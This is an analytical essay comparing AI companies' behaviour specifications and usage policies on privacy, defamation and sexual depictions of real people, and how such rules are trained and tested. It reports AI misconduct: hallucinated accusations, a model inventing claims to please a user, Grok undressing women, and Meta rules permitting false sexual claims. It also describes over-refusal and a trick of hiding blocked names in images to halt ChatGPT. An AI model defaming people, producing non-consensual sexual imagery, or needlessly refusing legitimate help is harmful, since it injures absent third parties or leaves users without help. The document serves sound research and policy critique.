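OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a behaviour specification, a document describing how the company's models should act. OpenAI has a fixed rule against giving out private information about people, whereas Anthropic asks Claude to weigh privacy against other values. Neither company has an equally definite rule against saying false things about people. Both rely mostly on general standards of honesty and accuracy, and on usage policies, the contract terms that restrict what customers may do with a model.

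These documents describe how companies intend their models to behave. OpenAI admits that its production models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers and found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

### OpenAI's privacy rule

The Model Spec of October 2025 makes protecting people's privacy a root rule, so no instruction in a conversation can override it. OpenAI tells the model to refuse requests for private or sensitive facts about a person, including facts that are already online. The model should therefore refuse to give a stranger the teacher's address, even though a land register lists it. This is close to Solove's view that a fact can remain private after somebody has exposed it.

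Public figures get less protection. The model should provide information about them that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email, and the model gives her office's contact details. When the user asks for her personal mobile number, the model declines and offers to help reach her through official channels.

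Another user asks for the home addresses, phone numbers and credit card details of everyone at a company called Acme, supposedly to propose a partnership. The model should withhold these and suggest a better way to approach the company. OpenAI counts a bare refusal as a violation, along with a response in which the model makes up likely email addresses for the staff and sends messages to see which ones bounce. The latter response combines invention with disclosure, because it tests which of the made-up addresses are real.

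OpenAI classes sensitive personal data as "restricted content", along with instructions for making weapons. It allows an exception for material that the user supplies, but not for a good cause or historical interest. The rule leaves some flexibility, because OpenAI also says that context helps determine whether information is private. For example, a journalist who asks about a minister's conviction doesn't need an exception if the conviction was never private.

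The privacy rule's only sentence about accuracy tells the model to use citations, where possible, to validate any personal data it gives. This would help with the teacher's invented theft conviction, because the model would find no page to cite.

### Text that the user supplies

OpenAI says the model should comply when a user uploads a school's alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. It reasons that the user already has the information, so rearranging it adds very little risk, and that many other tools could do the same. OpenAI also says the model should assume that the user has the right to provide the file, because its terms prohibit using its services to violate other people's rights.

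This exception covers the letter in request 2. It gives the right result for the sister arranging the teacher's care, but it also lets the model write a summary for the pupil's father who took the letter from her desk. OpenAI considers what the user already knows but neglects what the new version makes easier. Nuisance calls are easier to make from a spreadsheet than from a printed directory, and a parents' group is more likely to read a short summary than a hospital letter. OpenAI replies, in effect, that the model often lacks the context to judge such cases, and that the company can respond to misuse by monitoring accounts and blocking requests.

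The exception does not let the model fill in missing parts, so if someone has blacked out the diagnosis in the letter, the model should not guess it. The exception also covers only information, not actions. If the father asks an agent to email the summary to other parents, a separate root rule requires the model to consider whether the recipients are trustworthy and whether the disclosure is reasonable. But that rule mainly protects material that users and developers have entrusted to the model, and under it the model checks for their authorisation, not the teacher's consent.

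The same rule includes a precaution that would also help private people. When a user tries to extract confidential instructions, the model's refusal should neither confirm nor deny anything about their contents. OpenAI's privacy rule lacks this precaution, which would keep a refusal from suggesting that the teacher has a criminal record.

### False statements in the Model Spec

None of the limits in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is specifically about defamation. The omission is significant because *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's February 2025 announcement, describes the section on limits as "intended to be comprehensive". In the same announcement, OpenAI treated privacy as a limit, writing that the model should never give detailed instructions for "building a bomb or violating personal privacy", but it placed factual accuracy in a different section, on basic standards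 of competence.

The Model Spec's overview mentions damaging inaccuracies about people as an example of an execution error, alongside wrong doses of medicine. OpenAI wrote the overview mainly for human readers, and it has no level of authority. Treating a hallucination as a mistake is reasonable, since nobody wanted it and a rule against mistakes would add little. But some of the suggested remedies, such as expressing uncertainty and helping users make informed decisions, are meant to protect the user. They do little for the teacher if a landlord hears that she "may" be a thief and picks another tenant.

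In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises from users, according to its *Model Release Notes*. If a parent asks why the school hired a teacher with a theft conviction, a model that speculates about the school's motives without questioning the conviction supports the accusation, even if it invents nothing itself.

Several rules apply to requested inventions, but none fits them well. The forged report of the teacher's arrest might break the root rule against helping with illicit behaviour if the user reveals an illegal purpose. It might also break the system-level rule to operate within the law. OpenAI says that spam and scams are hard to prevent through the model's behaviour because they depend on how people use the content afterwards. The harm from a fake arrest report can also depend on its later use, since it might be a prop for a school play.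 But when the user gives a real woman's full name and school and asks for something that will pass as news, the request itself is good evidence of the likely harm.

The rule against abusing individuals is only a user-level default, so the model should not be gratuitously insulting unless the user explicitly tells it to be. OpenAI's example is a short, balding computer science professor who asks the model to roast him, and OpenAI says elsewhere that a request to be roasted should generally take priority over the rule. The professor has agreed to be insulted, but as written, the rule also lets a user order insults about the teacher, who hasn't. In the only example about an absent person, a user complains that a coworker types slowly, and the model sympathises without mocking him. The example doesn't show what the model should do if the user then asks for insults.

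Insults that demean someone because of a protected characteristic, such as religion or sexual orientation, break a root rule. The model should refuse to write taunts about a gay pupil even if the user insists.

OpenAI's rules on sexual material focus more on the content than on the person depicted. A root rule bans sexual content involving minors, whether real or fictional. A system-level rule restricts erotica about adults, with exceptions for contexts such as art, science and news. OpenAI can relax this rule, but users cannot. In a comment on plans for an adult mode, OpenAI promised a hard line against "sexual deepfakes and revenge porn". The phrase pairs a fabrication with a disclosure, much as the TAKE IT DOWN Act does. However, such comments do not instruct the model, and a written story like the one in request 6 is not clearly a deepfake.

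### From the first version to October 2026

The first Model Spec, from May 2024, was much shorter. It already had a rule on privacy but none on defamation. Under its rule on the law, the assistant should not promote, facilitate or engage in illegal activity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, objected that American law does not require this much.

In September 2025 OpenAI put root rules above system messages, which had previously had top-level authority. It also told models to favour safe completions, which give as much help as is safe and leave out the harmful part.

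OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec again on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values in situations their instructions do not address. OpenAI now lists five main values, under which models should do what people actually intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, support people's ability to make their own choices, and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that "care" includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. That could cover the teacher, although a user is affected too. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change.

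In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts. He finds the hierarchy of instructions fundamentally unchanged, but the explanation of what root rules are for now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on "exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws". Mowshowitz considers this a bad change, but it does make the document more consistent, because the 2025 explanation did not mention privacy even though one of the root rules protected it. The new phrase covers disclosure directly, but it covers fabrication only where the law forbids it.

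OpenAI also replaced its list of risks, which had been misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The new list is manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. "Third parties" here means outsiders who try to manipulate the model, for example through text hidden on a web page, not people like the teacher.

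Mowshowitz would have separated misaligned goals from execution errors, and false claims about people show why. A model may call the teacher a thief because it confuses her with someone else, or because it is trying to please a user who obviously wants bad news about her. Better fact-checking would help with the first problem but might not fix the second.

The most relevant addition covers the use of memories, files and earlier conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from a German site for IT professionals, reports that OpenAI now asks for "contextual integrity", Nissenbaum's term. Information that suits a private answer may be out of place in an email or a shared document, and the model should not mention information merely because it is available. In OpenAI's example, a user had told the model that she was pregnant, and the model must not reveal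 this when it drafts a message to her colleagues.

The woman in this example is the user, so she can read the draft before it goes out. The same reasoning should protect the teacher when her sister's assistant finds the diagnosis in a mailbox, but the example does not cover that case. KIberblick advises companies to keep other people's personal data out of an assistant's memory.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples are easy cases, where several reasons support the same answer, so they do not teach the model what to do in difficult ones. The pregnancy example has this weakness, because hardly anyone would want an assistant to announce a user's pregnancy to her colleagues. A more useful example would be a head teacher who needs a staffing plan that makes little sense unless the staff know why a colleague will be away until March. According to Constantin, OpenAI is asking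 the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic relies more on judgement and less on rules. In its January 2026 constitution, Askell and Carlsmith list privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh when a request might do harm. The list, which is in no particular order, also includes creative expression and access to information.

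The constitution also has seven hard constraints, which Claude must never break, whatever the instructions or arguments. They concern dangers such as weapons of mass destruction, attacks on power grids and illegitimate seizures of power. Only the ban on child sexual abuse material deals with depictions of people. The list does not include revealing the teacher's address or defaming her, but that does not mean Anthropic considers either acceptable. A hard constraint on private information would need too many exceptions, such as one for the nurse who reports a drunken surgeon.

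In other cases, Claude should consider how likely and severe the harm is, whether it is reversible, and how many people it would affect. It should also consider whether those at risk have consented, how directly Claude would be responsible, and how much its help adds to what is freely available. Some of these factors clearly favour the teacher, because she has not consented to a stranger having her address and the disclosure could not be reversed.

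However, the availability factor works against her, because Claude could decide that an address in a public register is freely available and that repeating it does little harm. OpenAI rules out this reasoning by protecting private information even when it is already online. Under Anthropic's approach, Claude can also protect the address if it considers the effort needed to find it, but this depends on its judgement in each conversation.

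Anthropic's constitution for Claude suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response for the whole group. Most people who ask where a teacher lives may want to send her a card, but they can send it to the school. A refusal barely inconveniences them, and an answer could help a stalker, so Claude should decline.

Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does without instructions than for what a user asks it to do. The standard is also higher for harm Claude causes directly than for harm other people freely choose to cause with its help. By both standards, inventing a conviction in reply to an honest question is more serious than forging an arrest report on request. Nobody asked Claude to invent the conviction, and it causes the harm directly, whereas the user asked for the report and has to circulate it himself. Defamation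 law assigns blame in much the same way.

The difficulty is that the forged report is easier for the model to recognise and prevent. It is better covered by another part of the constitution, where Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude to a conscientious professional, who would not harm or deceive third parties on a client's behalf. A forged report deceives its readers and harms the teacher.

The constitution's standards of honesty are almost as strict as its hard constraints. Claude should basically never lie to or deceive the people it interacts with. These standards apply to sincere assertions, which are statements Claude puts forward as true. Fiction does not count as lying, nor do role-play and persuasive essays that the user has requested. The standards therefore cover the answer about the conviction but not the comic spy story.

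Even so, the standard gives the teacher only indirect protection. A hallucination is not necessarily a lie, because the model may have no indication that the claim is false. Claude would, however, fail in its duty to express no more confidence than it has grounds for. The forged report does not deceive the user, who asked for a falsehood, so Claude has to judge it by the harm it would do.

Anthropic and OpenAI both make some of their firmest privacy promises to people who use AI. Anthropic says that a business that builds on Claude cannot make it help violate users' privacy illegally. One of OpenAI's highest principles commits the company to protecting individuals' privacy "in their interactions with AI". An absent third party has no such interaction, but OpenAI still protects her with its root rule, while Anthropic leaves Claude to weigh her privacy against other considerations.

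### What usage policies forbid

A company can suspend a customer for breaking its usage policy even if the model did what he asked. The teacher generally cannot enforce the policy because she is not a party to the contract. The table below summarises what five companies' policies forbid.

| Policy | Private information | Invented or deceptive depictions | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, October 2025** | Compiling, monitoring or distributing people's private information without authorisation | Defamation, impersonation, and using a likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic | Intimate content without consent |
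| **Anthropic, September 2025** | Sharing personal information without consent, or collecting private data without permission | Deceptive or misleading information about a person | Sexually explicit content in general |
| **Google, December 2024** | Using personal data without legally required consent, or tracking people without consent | Impersonating anyone, living or dead, in order to deceive | Intimate images without consent, and pornography |
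| **Meta, for Llama 4, April 2025** | Illegally collecting, disclosing, generating or inferring private information | Defamatory content, and impersonation without consent or a legal right | Criminal sexual activity |
| **xAI, 2025** | Violating a person's privacy | Violating a person's right of publicity | Pornographic depictions of a person's likeness |

OpenAI lists its rule on likeness under privacy, near a ban on building facial recognition databases without consent. A realistic fake video reveals no secret, so that placement makes sense only if privacy includes control over one's own image, as Bloustein and the German courts believed. But the rule applies only where the fake could confuse people, so it combines consent, which matters in theories of dignity, with deception, which matters in defamation law.

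Meta's clause on private information is the only one in the table that expressly mentions generating and inferring such information as well as disclosing it. This wording fits the case in which a model guesses from a photograph that the teacher is pregnant. A user could break the rule even if the guess was wrong, so nobody would have to ask her whether it was true.

Google allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes, or when the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. In separate guidelines for its Gemini app, Google says the assistant should not produce inaccuracies that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. The list does not include reputation. An invented conviction that gets the teacher fired would harm her finances, but one that only makes her neighbours avoid her might not be covered.

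xAI's ban on pornographic likenesses did not stop Grok from undressing women in photographs on X. Part of the problem may be the word "pornographic", which does not clearly cover a picture of a woman in a bikini. More importantly, a contract with customers is a weak safeguard when the company's own product makes the forbidden picture on request.

Companies may also give their models unpublished instructions. In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal standards document at Meta allowed its chatbots to write an article falsely claiming that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as the chatbot added that the claim was untrue. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it was revising it, but did not comment on this example.

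The example follows the logic of defamation law, since readers who believe the disclaimer are not deceived. It does not address the objection that the article can still harm someone's dignity by leading strangers to speculate about their sexual health. In Europe, it might also conflict with the *Russmedia* ruling on false sexual claims.

### Consent in image and video products

OpenAI has tried several rules for depicting real people's faces. Its image generator DALL·E 3, released in 2023, was supposed to decline requests that named a public figure. In March 2025 the company introduced an image generator in ChatGPT that could depict adult public figures unless they opted out. Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, said the company wanted to replace blanket refusals with rules aimed at preventing real harm. She added that it did not want to decide who was important enough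 to deserve special protection.

An opt-out list permits satire about politicians who would never agree to it, but it puts the burden on the person depicted, who has to know that the list exists. It does little for the teacher. The model can't produce her likeness unless someone uploads a photograph of her, so her protection depends on the rules for editing uploaded photographs.

OpenAI chose the opposite arrangement for Sora, the video app it launched in September 2025. Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded themselves, chose who could use their likeness, and could withdraw permission later. They could also see every video they appeared in, including other users' unpublished drafts. At launch, OpenAI blocked depictions of living public figures who had not opted in and did not let users upload photographs of real people. Getting consent directly from the person depicted solved much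 of the problem of verifying it, because the app did not have to rely on another user's word.

In October 2025 OpenAI let people who had agreed to appear in videos add restrictions, for example to keep their likeness out of political videos. De Ruiter's account of deepfakes supports this change, because she thinks it matters whether the person would object to the particular scene.

The consent rule also did not cover dead people. Users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and on October 16, 2025, OpenAI suspended depictions of him at his estate's request. OpenAI said there were strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control how their likeness is used. It allowed representatives of other recently deceased public figures to ask for the same treatment. The suspension protected King from degradation,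 but giving families control could also block a good history lesson or a fair joke.

Four days later OpenAI issued a joint statement with the actor Bryan Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies. Sora had produced his voice and likeness without his consent. OpenAI expressed regret, said it had strengthened its safeguards, and repeated its support for the NO FAKES Act. The advocacy group Public Citizen was not satisfied, and in November it asked OpenAI to withdraw Sora. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app.

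OpenAI treated the same kind of fabrication in opposite ways in its two products. It required a living celebrity's permission for a video but allowed a still picture unless the celebrity objected. Video is usually more convincing, and Sora also included sound, which gave some reason for the stricter rule. But a realistic still picture of the teacher being arrested could deceive her neighbours just as well.

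### Do the companies explain the difference?

Neither OpenAI's Model Spec of 2025 nor Anthropic's constitution gives a reason for treating disclosure and fabrication differently as such. OpenAI comes closest when it says that misuse such as scams depends on what people do with content after the model produces it. One could argue from this that the model has to prevent disclosures because they do harm as soon as the wrong person reads them, while contracts and monitoring can deal with requested inventions later because they harm someone only if the user circulates them.

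This is a fair reason to be lenient about jokes and stories, but not about hallucinations or sexual images. A landlord who reads an invented conviction can reject the teacher without sharing it with anyone, and sexual images can wrong her even if they never leave the user's computer.

OpenAI's policy work shows a similar division. Its public policy agenda of June 2026 groups deepfakes with content provenance, meaning records of where a picture or video came from, and lists both under resilience, next to education and jobs, rather than under safety (OpenAI, 2026). Provenance helps viewers learn whether a video is real, but it is much less use to a woman depicted in a deepfake who objects to people looking at it.

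Anthropic's factors could support being stricter about disclosure, because a revealed secret is hard to reverse, or equally about hallucinations, because Claude is directly responsible for them. Askell and Carlsmith do not say how to compare the two. They want Claude to use judgement, so they may not think a general answer is possible.

The companies' practice is easier to explain than to justify. In 2024, OpenAI already had privacy among its few rules, but it treated false statements mainly as errors that better models would make less often. Although models have become more accurate, users can still ask them for falsehoods. OpenAI could close this gap by adopting the rule that defamation law suggests, which is not to help users present damaging inventions as fact.

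## How each theory changes trained refusals

If OpenAI added a rule against helping users present damaging inventions as fact, the company would have to turn it into training examples before it changed any model. To write those examples, someone would have to decide how the model should answer a user who asks for a realistic report of the teacher's arrest. People who start from secrecy, reputation or dignity would sometimes choose different answers.

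### From a written rule to a refusal

A company usually starts by collecting requests, including some that the model should refuse under the rule and some that only resemble them. People or other models then write good answers, or label sample answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Fine-tuning adjusts the model until it tends to produce answers like the approved ones. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes next, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely.

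The model learns whatever pattern predicts the approved answers, and that pattern may differ from the rule. If every refused request in the training set contains a private person's full name, and no other request does, the model can score perfectly by refusing whenever it sees such a name. It will then refuse the comic spy story too. To prevent this, the company needs pairs of similar requests that should get different answers, such as the spy story and the arrest report about the same teacher.

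OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models depart from its published rules. A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. Training may also lag behind changes to the rules or accidentally teach something that contradicts them, and it cannot cover everything users will ask.

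Examples can also push a model to answer when it should ask a question. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) tested whether models could identify defamatory posts by checking the elements of the offence one at a time, starting with whether the post has a target that can be defamed. Many posts leave this open, because a word like "they" could refer to anyone. Gemma-4 26B declined to decide 657 times, 648 of them in one set-up that gave it explicit instructions but no examples. It was far more likely to decide when the prompt included worked examples as earlier turns of a conversation. These examples were not training data, but a training set in which every request gets a firm answer could easily have the same effect.

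OpenAI tries to teach the reasoning as well as the answer. In deliberative alignment, the method it used for o1 and o3, a model answers each training request with the relevant policy included. A second model that can also read the policy discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the request and trains the model to reproduce the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it.

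### Safe completions

Models trained this way still mainly decided whether to help or refuse, and the wording of a request could mislead them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example in which o3 calculated how to ignite a firework compound at a distance for a user who asked in technical language, but refused a user who asked for the same information more bluntly. For GPT-5, OpenAI shifted the emphasis from the user's apparent intention to the content of the answer. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that gives a short reason and suggests alternatives.

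In the reinforcement learning stage, one grader scores the answer's helpfulness, *h*, and another scores its safety, *s*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Good alternatives count as helpful even when the model declines the original task. The following invented scores show how the formula would treat four answers to the request for an arrest report if OpenAI had a rule against such reports.

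| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The realistic report, as requested | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same report with "satire" in small print at the end | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| A realistic report about an invented teacher at an invented school | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The choice of theory affects the safety score. A grader who follows defamation law would give a clearly labelled sexual story about the teacher a 1, while one who follows the dignity rule would give it a 0. If the policy has no rule on the subject, the grader has no reason to deduct anything, and training rewards the model for doing whatever the user asked.

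Every request in this system also belongs to a safety category, such as privacy or erotic content, and each category has its own policy. The sexual story would probably fall under erotic content. Unless that category's policy distinguishes real people from invented ones, the model will not learn to do so either.

The method seems to work well where OpenAI has tested it. On about 9,000 prompts based on real ChatGPT use, the GPT-5 reasoning model gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the user's purpose was unclear and by 10 when it was plainly harmful. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so Yuan and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in whether they received safe-completion or refusal training. Human reviewers found them about equally safe on requests related to crime (90% against 87%). They judged the safe-completion model more helpful in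 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%.

More than half of the study's 9,000 prompts concerned crime. The rest covered erotic content, hate and sensitive information, so there was no category for false statements about people. Later work, such as *ALTSTEER* (2026), tries to improve the content of refusals without changing which requests the model refuses.

Safe completions also suit some disclosures better than others. A summary of the teacher's letter is still useful without the diagnosis. But a general version of an address is either useless or still dangerous, since a stranger who knows only the street can knock on every door.

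### Where hazard lists put the three harms

Companies also put filters around their models, often smaller models that read the request or the answer and can block it. A filter's builder needs a list of hazards. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a list of twelve from MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) adopted this list for a small filter so that its results could be compared with others'. Llama Guard 3, a filter model that Meta released in 2024, defines privacy and defamation in nearly the same way as the MLCommons list.

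Both lists label privacy and defamation separately. In AILuminate, an answer breaks the privacy rule if it contains sensitive, non-public information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security, such as a home address, password or bank account number. It breaks the defamation rule if it is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation.

The privacy definition is much narrower than privacy law. The teacher's diagnosis does not obviously threaten any of the three kinds of security, so the rule would probably allow an accurate account of her illness. The rule might also allow her address if it is in a public register, because publicly available information is permitted. OpenAI's own privacy rule would not allow the address to be disclosed.

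The word "verifiably" weakens the defamation label for private people. A grader can look up a minister's criminal record but not a teacher's. AILuminate allows damaging information that "appears to be true", and its guidance says annotators tend to treat truly ambiguous content as benign. A convincing hallucination about an obscure person could therefore pass grading more easily than the same claim about someone famous, even though the famous person has a better chance of correcting it.

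Neither list has a label for injuries to dignity. AILuminate puts sharing intimate images without consent under sex-related crimes. A written sexual story about the teacher would more likely count as sexual content, which developers may exclude from the test when their product is meant to produce it. If a developer excludes it, no category clearly distinguishes a story about her from one about an invented woman. The hate category would not help much, since it permits demeaning people for their profession.

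A company can label harms separately and still treat them the same way. AILuminate's annotators need only decide whether an answer breaks any of the rules, not which one. But labels affect what people collect and count. The benchmark has 24,000 prompts, with 2,000 for each hazard, so defamation has as many as privacy, and there is no separate set for dignity.

### The six requests under each theory

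The table below applies the three rules to the requests about the teacher. The labels show what the theories imply, and no company has published them. They cover cases where the user gives no further explanation and the model has no reliable source for a conviction.

| Request | Privacy rule | Defamation rule | Dignity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Her home address** | **Refuse.** A stranger should not have it; suggest writing to the school | **Comply** if a reliable page gives it, since a correct address does not harm her reputation | **Comply.** An address does not depict her, although a broader idea of dignity would support refusing |
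| **2. A summary of the letter with her diagnosis** | **Comply in part.** Include the diagnosis only if the intended reader could properly know it | **Comply.** An accurate summary says nothing false | **Comply in part.** Illness is intimate, so omit details the reader does not need |
| **3. "Who is she?", where the model is about to invent a theft conviction** | **Comply in part.** Give her public role at the school and do not discuss criminal records | **Correct.** Remove the conviction, or retract it if the model has already stated it | **Correct.** A false biography misrepresents her |
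| **4. A realistic news report of an arrest that never happened** | **Refuse.** Readers would treat it as information about her criminal record | **Comply in part.** Offer an obvious joke or an invented teacher | **Comply in part.** Offer an invented teacher, since a realistic report gives her a false public image |
| **5. A comic story in which she is an incompetent spy** | **Comply.** It reveals nothing private | **Comply.** Nobody would believe it | **Comply.** It is neither intimate nor degrading |
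| **6. A sexual story about her, marked as fiction** | **Refuse.** Her sex life is a sensitive subject even if the details are invented | **Comply.** Readers know it is untrue | **Refuse.** She has not consented to an intimate depiction |

All three theories permit the spy story and forbid the arrest report as requested. They disagree about what the model may offer instead, but a user who really wants a prop for a school play can get a report with an invented name under any of them except a strict privacy rule that has the model refuse without offering an alternative. Even under that rule, a safe completion about a fictional person would reveal nothing about the real woman.

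The theories disagree most about the address and the sexual story. A model trained only on defamation law would learn to look for a source or a fiction label. It would get better at finding people for stalkers as its search improved, and users would learn to add the word "fiction" to anything degrading.

A privacy rule would teach the model to avoid combinations of names and sensitive subjects, which could produce bad refusals as well as good ones. The sister arranging the teacher's care may need the diagnosis more than anything else in the letter, and a model that always deletes mentions of illness would send her a useless summary. The same model might decline to discuss a minister's published conviction because the request contains a name and a crime.

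Suppose the model has already said that a woman has a criminal conviction, and the user asks whether this is true. Under the defamation rule, the model would say that it has no evidence of a conviction. Under the privacy rule, it would withdraw the statement but neither confirm nor deny a conviction. If it told users whenever it had no evidence of a conviction, they could infer from its refusals that other people had real ones.

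A model trained only on dignity could become too protective of powerful people, who are often the quickest to call criticism degrading. An Associated Press story carried by WCBI, *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), reports that Claude wrote pamphlets criticising Donald Trump or Charles III when asked, but declined to write one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. The study behind the story was about government restrictions on speech, and a theory of dignity may have played no part in Claude's refusals. But insulting the king is a crime in Thailand, so a model that followed local ideas of respect would behave similarly.

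A company might try to avoid choosing a theory by training the strictest answer in each row. The results are tolerable for the six requests, since the model would still write the spy story, but bad for the nurse who wants help reporting that a surgeon operates drunk. Her complaint contains private health information and a damaging claim that the model cannot verify, so both the privacy rule and the defamation rule would make the model less likely to help. The model should help her describe what she saw, as her own account, to the people who can investigate it.

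For each row, training data therefore need variations that call for a different answer, such as the same question about a minister's conviction or the same story about an invented woman.

### ChatGPT's blocked names

A company can also respond to a legal complaint without retraining its model. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) explains that the errors users noticed in late 2024 came from a hard-coded filter that stopped ChatGPT's output whenever certain names came up. The names included Australian whistleblower Brian Hood, law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, and Guido Scorza. The filter did not affect OpenAI's service for developers, which suggests the company had changed the product around the model rather than the model itself.

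The filter probably began with Hood, who had threatened to sue over the invented prison term. ChatGPT had also falsely accused Turley of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. Turley had not sued and said OpenAI had never contacted him. Mark Walters had sued, but his name worked normally when Ars Technica tried it, so lawsuits alone do not explain which names were filtered.

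Privacy law may also explain some of the blocked names. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggests that Scorza's block followed a request to delete his data under the GDPR. This is speculation, but if it is right, OpenAI handled a privacy complaint the same way it handled complaints about false statements.

The filter was a poor remedy for either harm. It stopped ChatGPT from repeating the accusation against Turley, but also from describing his work. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), the Harvard research centre that Zittrain directs, posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT would not say who Zittrain was. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) complained that the company had defamed him and then deleted him, and that people in his position had little recourse.

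The block list also affected people who had nothing to do with the complaints. While the name David Mayer was on it, a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have got ChatGPT's help sorting a class list. The engineer Riley Goodside hid the name in faint letters in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. Someone could similarly put a blocked name on a web page to keep ChatGPT from processing the page.

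OpenAI removed the block on David Mayer in early December 2024 and told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Turley's block lasted until at least April 2025, when MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of a conservative media watchdog, asked about him and received the message "I'm unable to produce a response." There seems to be no later public account of whether the remaining names still trigger the filter.

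A temporary block can be reasonable when a model keeps repeating a serious falsehood and the company has no other quick way to stop it. The company should limit the block to that claim as far as possible, explain it to the user, and replace it once a better remedy is ready. When asked about a well-known professor, for example, the model could answer from reliable pages and leave out whatever they do not support.

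### Tests of refusals

Researchers have tested for over-refusal since at least 2023, when Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest. It has 200 unsafe prompts for comparison with 250 safe prompts of ten types, including requests for public information about public figures and for private details about fictional characters. A model that refuses to say where a cartoon character lives has learned to refuse questions about addresses whether or not an answer could hurt anyone. XSTest has no such prompts about private people, and no category for satire or invented stories about real people.

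*SpecEval* tests whether models follow their developers' published rules. GPT-4.1 wrote 2,360 test prompts, 20 for each statement in the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three models then judged whether the answers complied. Averaged across the three judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's rules 84% of the time, GPT-4.1 with OpenAI's 74% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash with Google's 64% of the time. The paper's introduction gives GPT-4.1's figure as 79% instead.

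These models are now old, and 20 prompts is a small sample for a rule as complicated as privacy. Such a test also cannot find gaps in the rules. If a document has no statement on defamation, the test has no prompts for it, and a model that readily forges arrest reports can still score well.

Wording can affect the scores too. The version of OpenAI's rules used in the test called for refusals of about one sentence, so Claude often failed that item by explaining itself at length. Safe completions now encourage reasons and alternatives, so an answer that lost points under the old rule could earn a higher reward today.

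In March 2026, OpenAI published Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that covers as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI reports that its models have improved broadly over time, but acknowledges that part of the difference comes from judging older models by newer rules.

More recent tests include harder cases about reputation. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests filters that receive a written policy along with each conversation. Its scenarios include a realistic comedic press release about a politician's scandalous behaviour, a roast that mixes jokes with factual claims, and an exposé of a local business owner based on anonymous tips. These scenarios are more useful than plain requests for lies, because a good policy has to address what the audience will believe and how strong the evidence is.

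The framing of a request may affect whether a model refuses more than the claim itself does. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked four leading models to produce fallacious arguments about the same 80 claims, varying the request's framing and the type of fallacy. Refusal rates for a single model differed by nearly 100 percentage points. This suggests that a test with only one wording per request could give a very misleading refusal rate. The result does not show how often a model would defame someone, because the claims were not about private people.

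### Tests of context-appropriate sharing

Tests of disclosure have developed further, mostly from Nissenbaum's idea that information should follow the norms of its setting. *PrivacyLens* (2024) gives a model the record of an agent's work so far and has it take the last step, such as sending a message. The test set has 493 scenarios, according to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), and reflects general American norms. GPT-4 carried out the earlier steps, so the test cannot show whether another model would have gathered the private information.

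A low leakage rate can be misleading because a model can achieve it by sending nothing, so *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) also reports leakage among helpful answers. The researchers trained two models to use tools more safely, without any privacy examples, and tested them on PrivacyLens.

| Model | Leakage, all answers | Leakage, helpful answers | Helpfulness (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
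| **Qwen2.5, before training** | 32% | 48% | 1.79 |
| **Qwen2.5, after** | 26% | 37% | 1.90 |
| **Phi-4, before training** | 38% | 42% | 2.61 |
| **Phi-4, after** | 32% | 41% | 2.27 |

Both models' overall leak rates fell by 6 percentage points. Qwen2.5 improved because it handled the information better, while most of Phi-4's improvement came with less helpful answers. A company that looked only at leak rates might mistake over-refusal for better privacy protection and reward it.

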